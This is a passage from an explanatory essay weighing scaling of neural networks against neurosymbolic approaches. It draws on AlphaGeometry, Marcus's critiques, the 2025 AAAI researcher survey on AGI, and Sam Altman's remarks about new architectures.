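But the recent progress came from the network, which improved through more compute, better data and reinforcement learning. Proof checkers and programming languages had existed for decades before language models could use them well. The tools are also general. Nobody had to write rules about prime numbers into Claude, whereas the doctors' knowledge had to be written into the 1970s program rule by rule. In that respect the new hybrids are close to what Sutton recommended, since a checker lets a system turn more search and learning into better results.

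In AlphaGeometry, it is hard to divide the credit between the neural network and the rule-based engine. Adding the network raised the engine's score from 14 to 25, but the engine's rules made every step of the proofs sound. Marcus seems to have been right that combining the two is valuable, but wrong to treat the combination as an alternative to scaling, since the larger networks made better use of the same tools.

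AI did need a different architecture if the term includes the software around a network, and developers have built that software. But the success of tools is evidence that the network itself doesn't need to be replaced, at least in mathematics and programming. Where no program can check the results exactly, symbolic tools add little yet, and most of the improvement has to come from the network. For example, agents have become much better at freelance projects, even though most of that work has no such checker.

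### What researchers thought in 2025

According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Over 60% thought that a system approaching human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* used the survey to introduce the case for neurosymbolic AI.

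The survey had 475 participants, two thirds of them from universities, so it is weaker evidence of what people who train the largest models think. Participants also chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, for example (AAAI, 2025). The 76% may therefore be a share of a smaller group with a particular interest in the question.

The answers also predate the progress of late 2025 and 2026. The accompanying study, by 24 experienced researchers, listed long-term planning among the weaknesses of current systems. The best models' time horizon on software tasks has since grown from about an hour to about a working week. Another weakness The Decoder mentions, the inability to learn continuously, has lasted longer.

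The respondents could still be right, since a system can prove the Riemann hypothesis and yet fall short of human flexibility. But what counts as "current approaches" keeps changing. A respondent who expected AGI to need symbolic tools might now see them as part of the current approach, while one who expected it to need a new kind of network would still think current approaches lack something it needs.

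Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also expects a new architecture. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, Marcus quotes him as betting that researchers, with AI's help, will find one that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. Marcus took this as an admission that scaling had failed, but someone who expects scaling to continue also has good reason to want a better architecture, because one with a better exponent makes each further increase in compute more valuable. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's advantage at 2017 compute levels was about 77-fold. Compute growing fivefold a year takes two years and eight months to increase that much.
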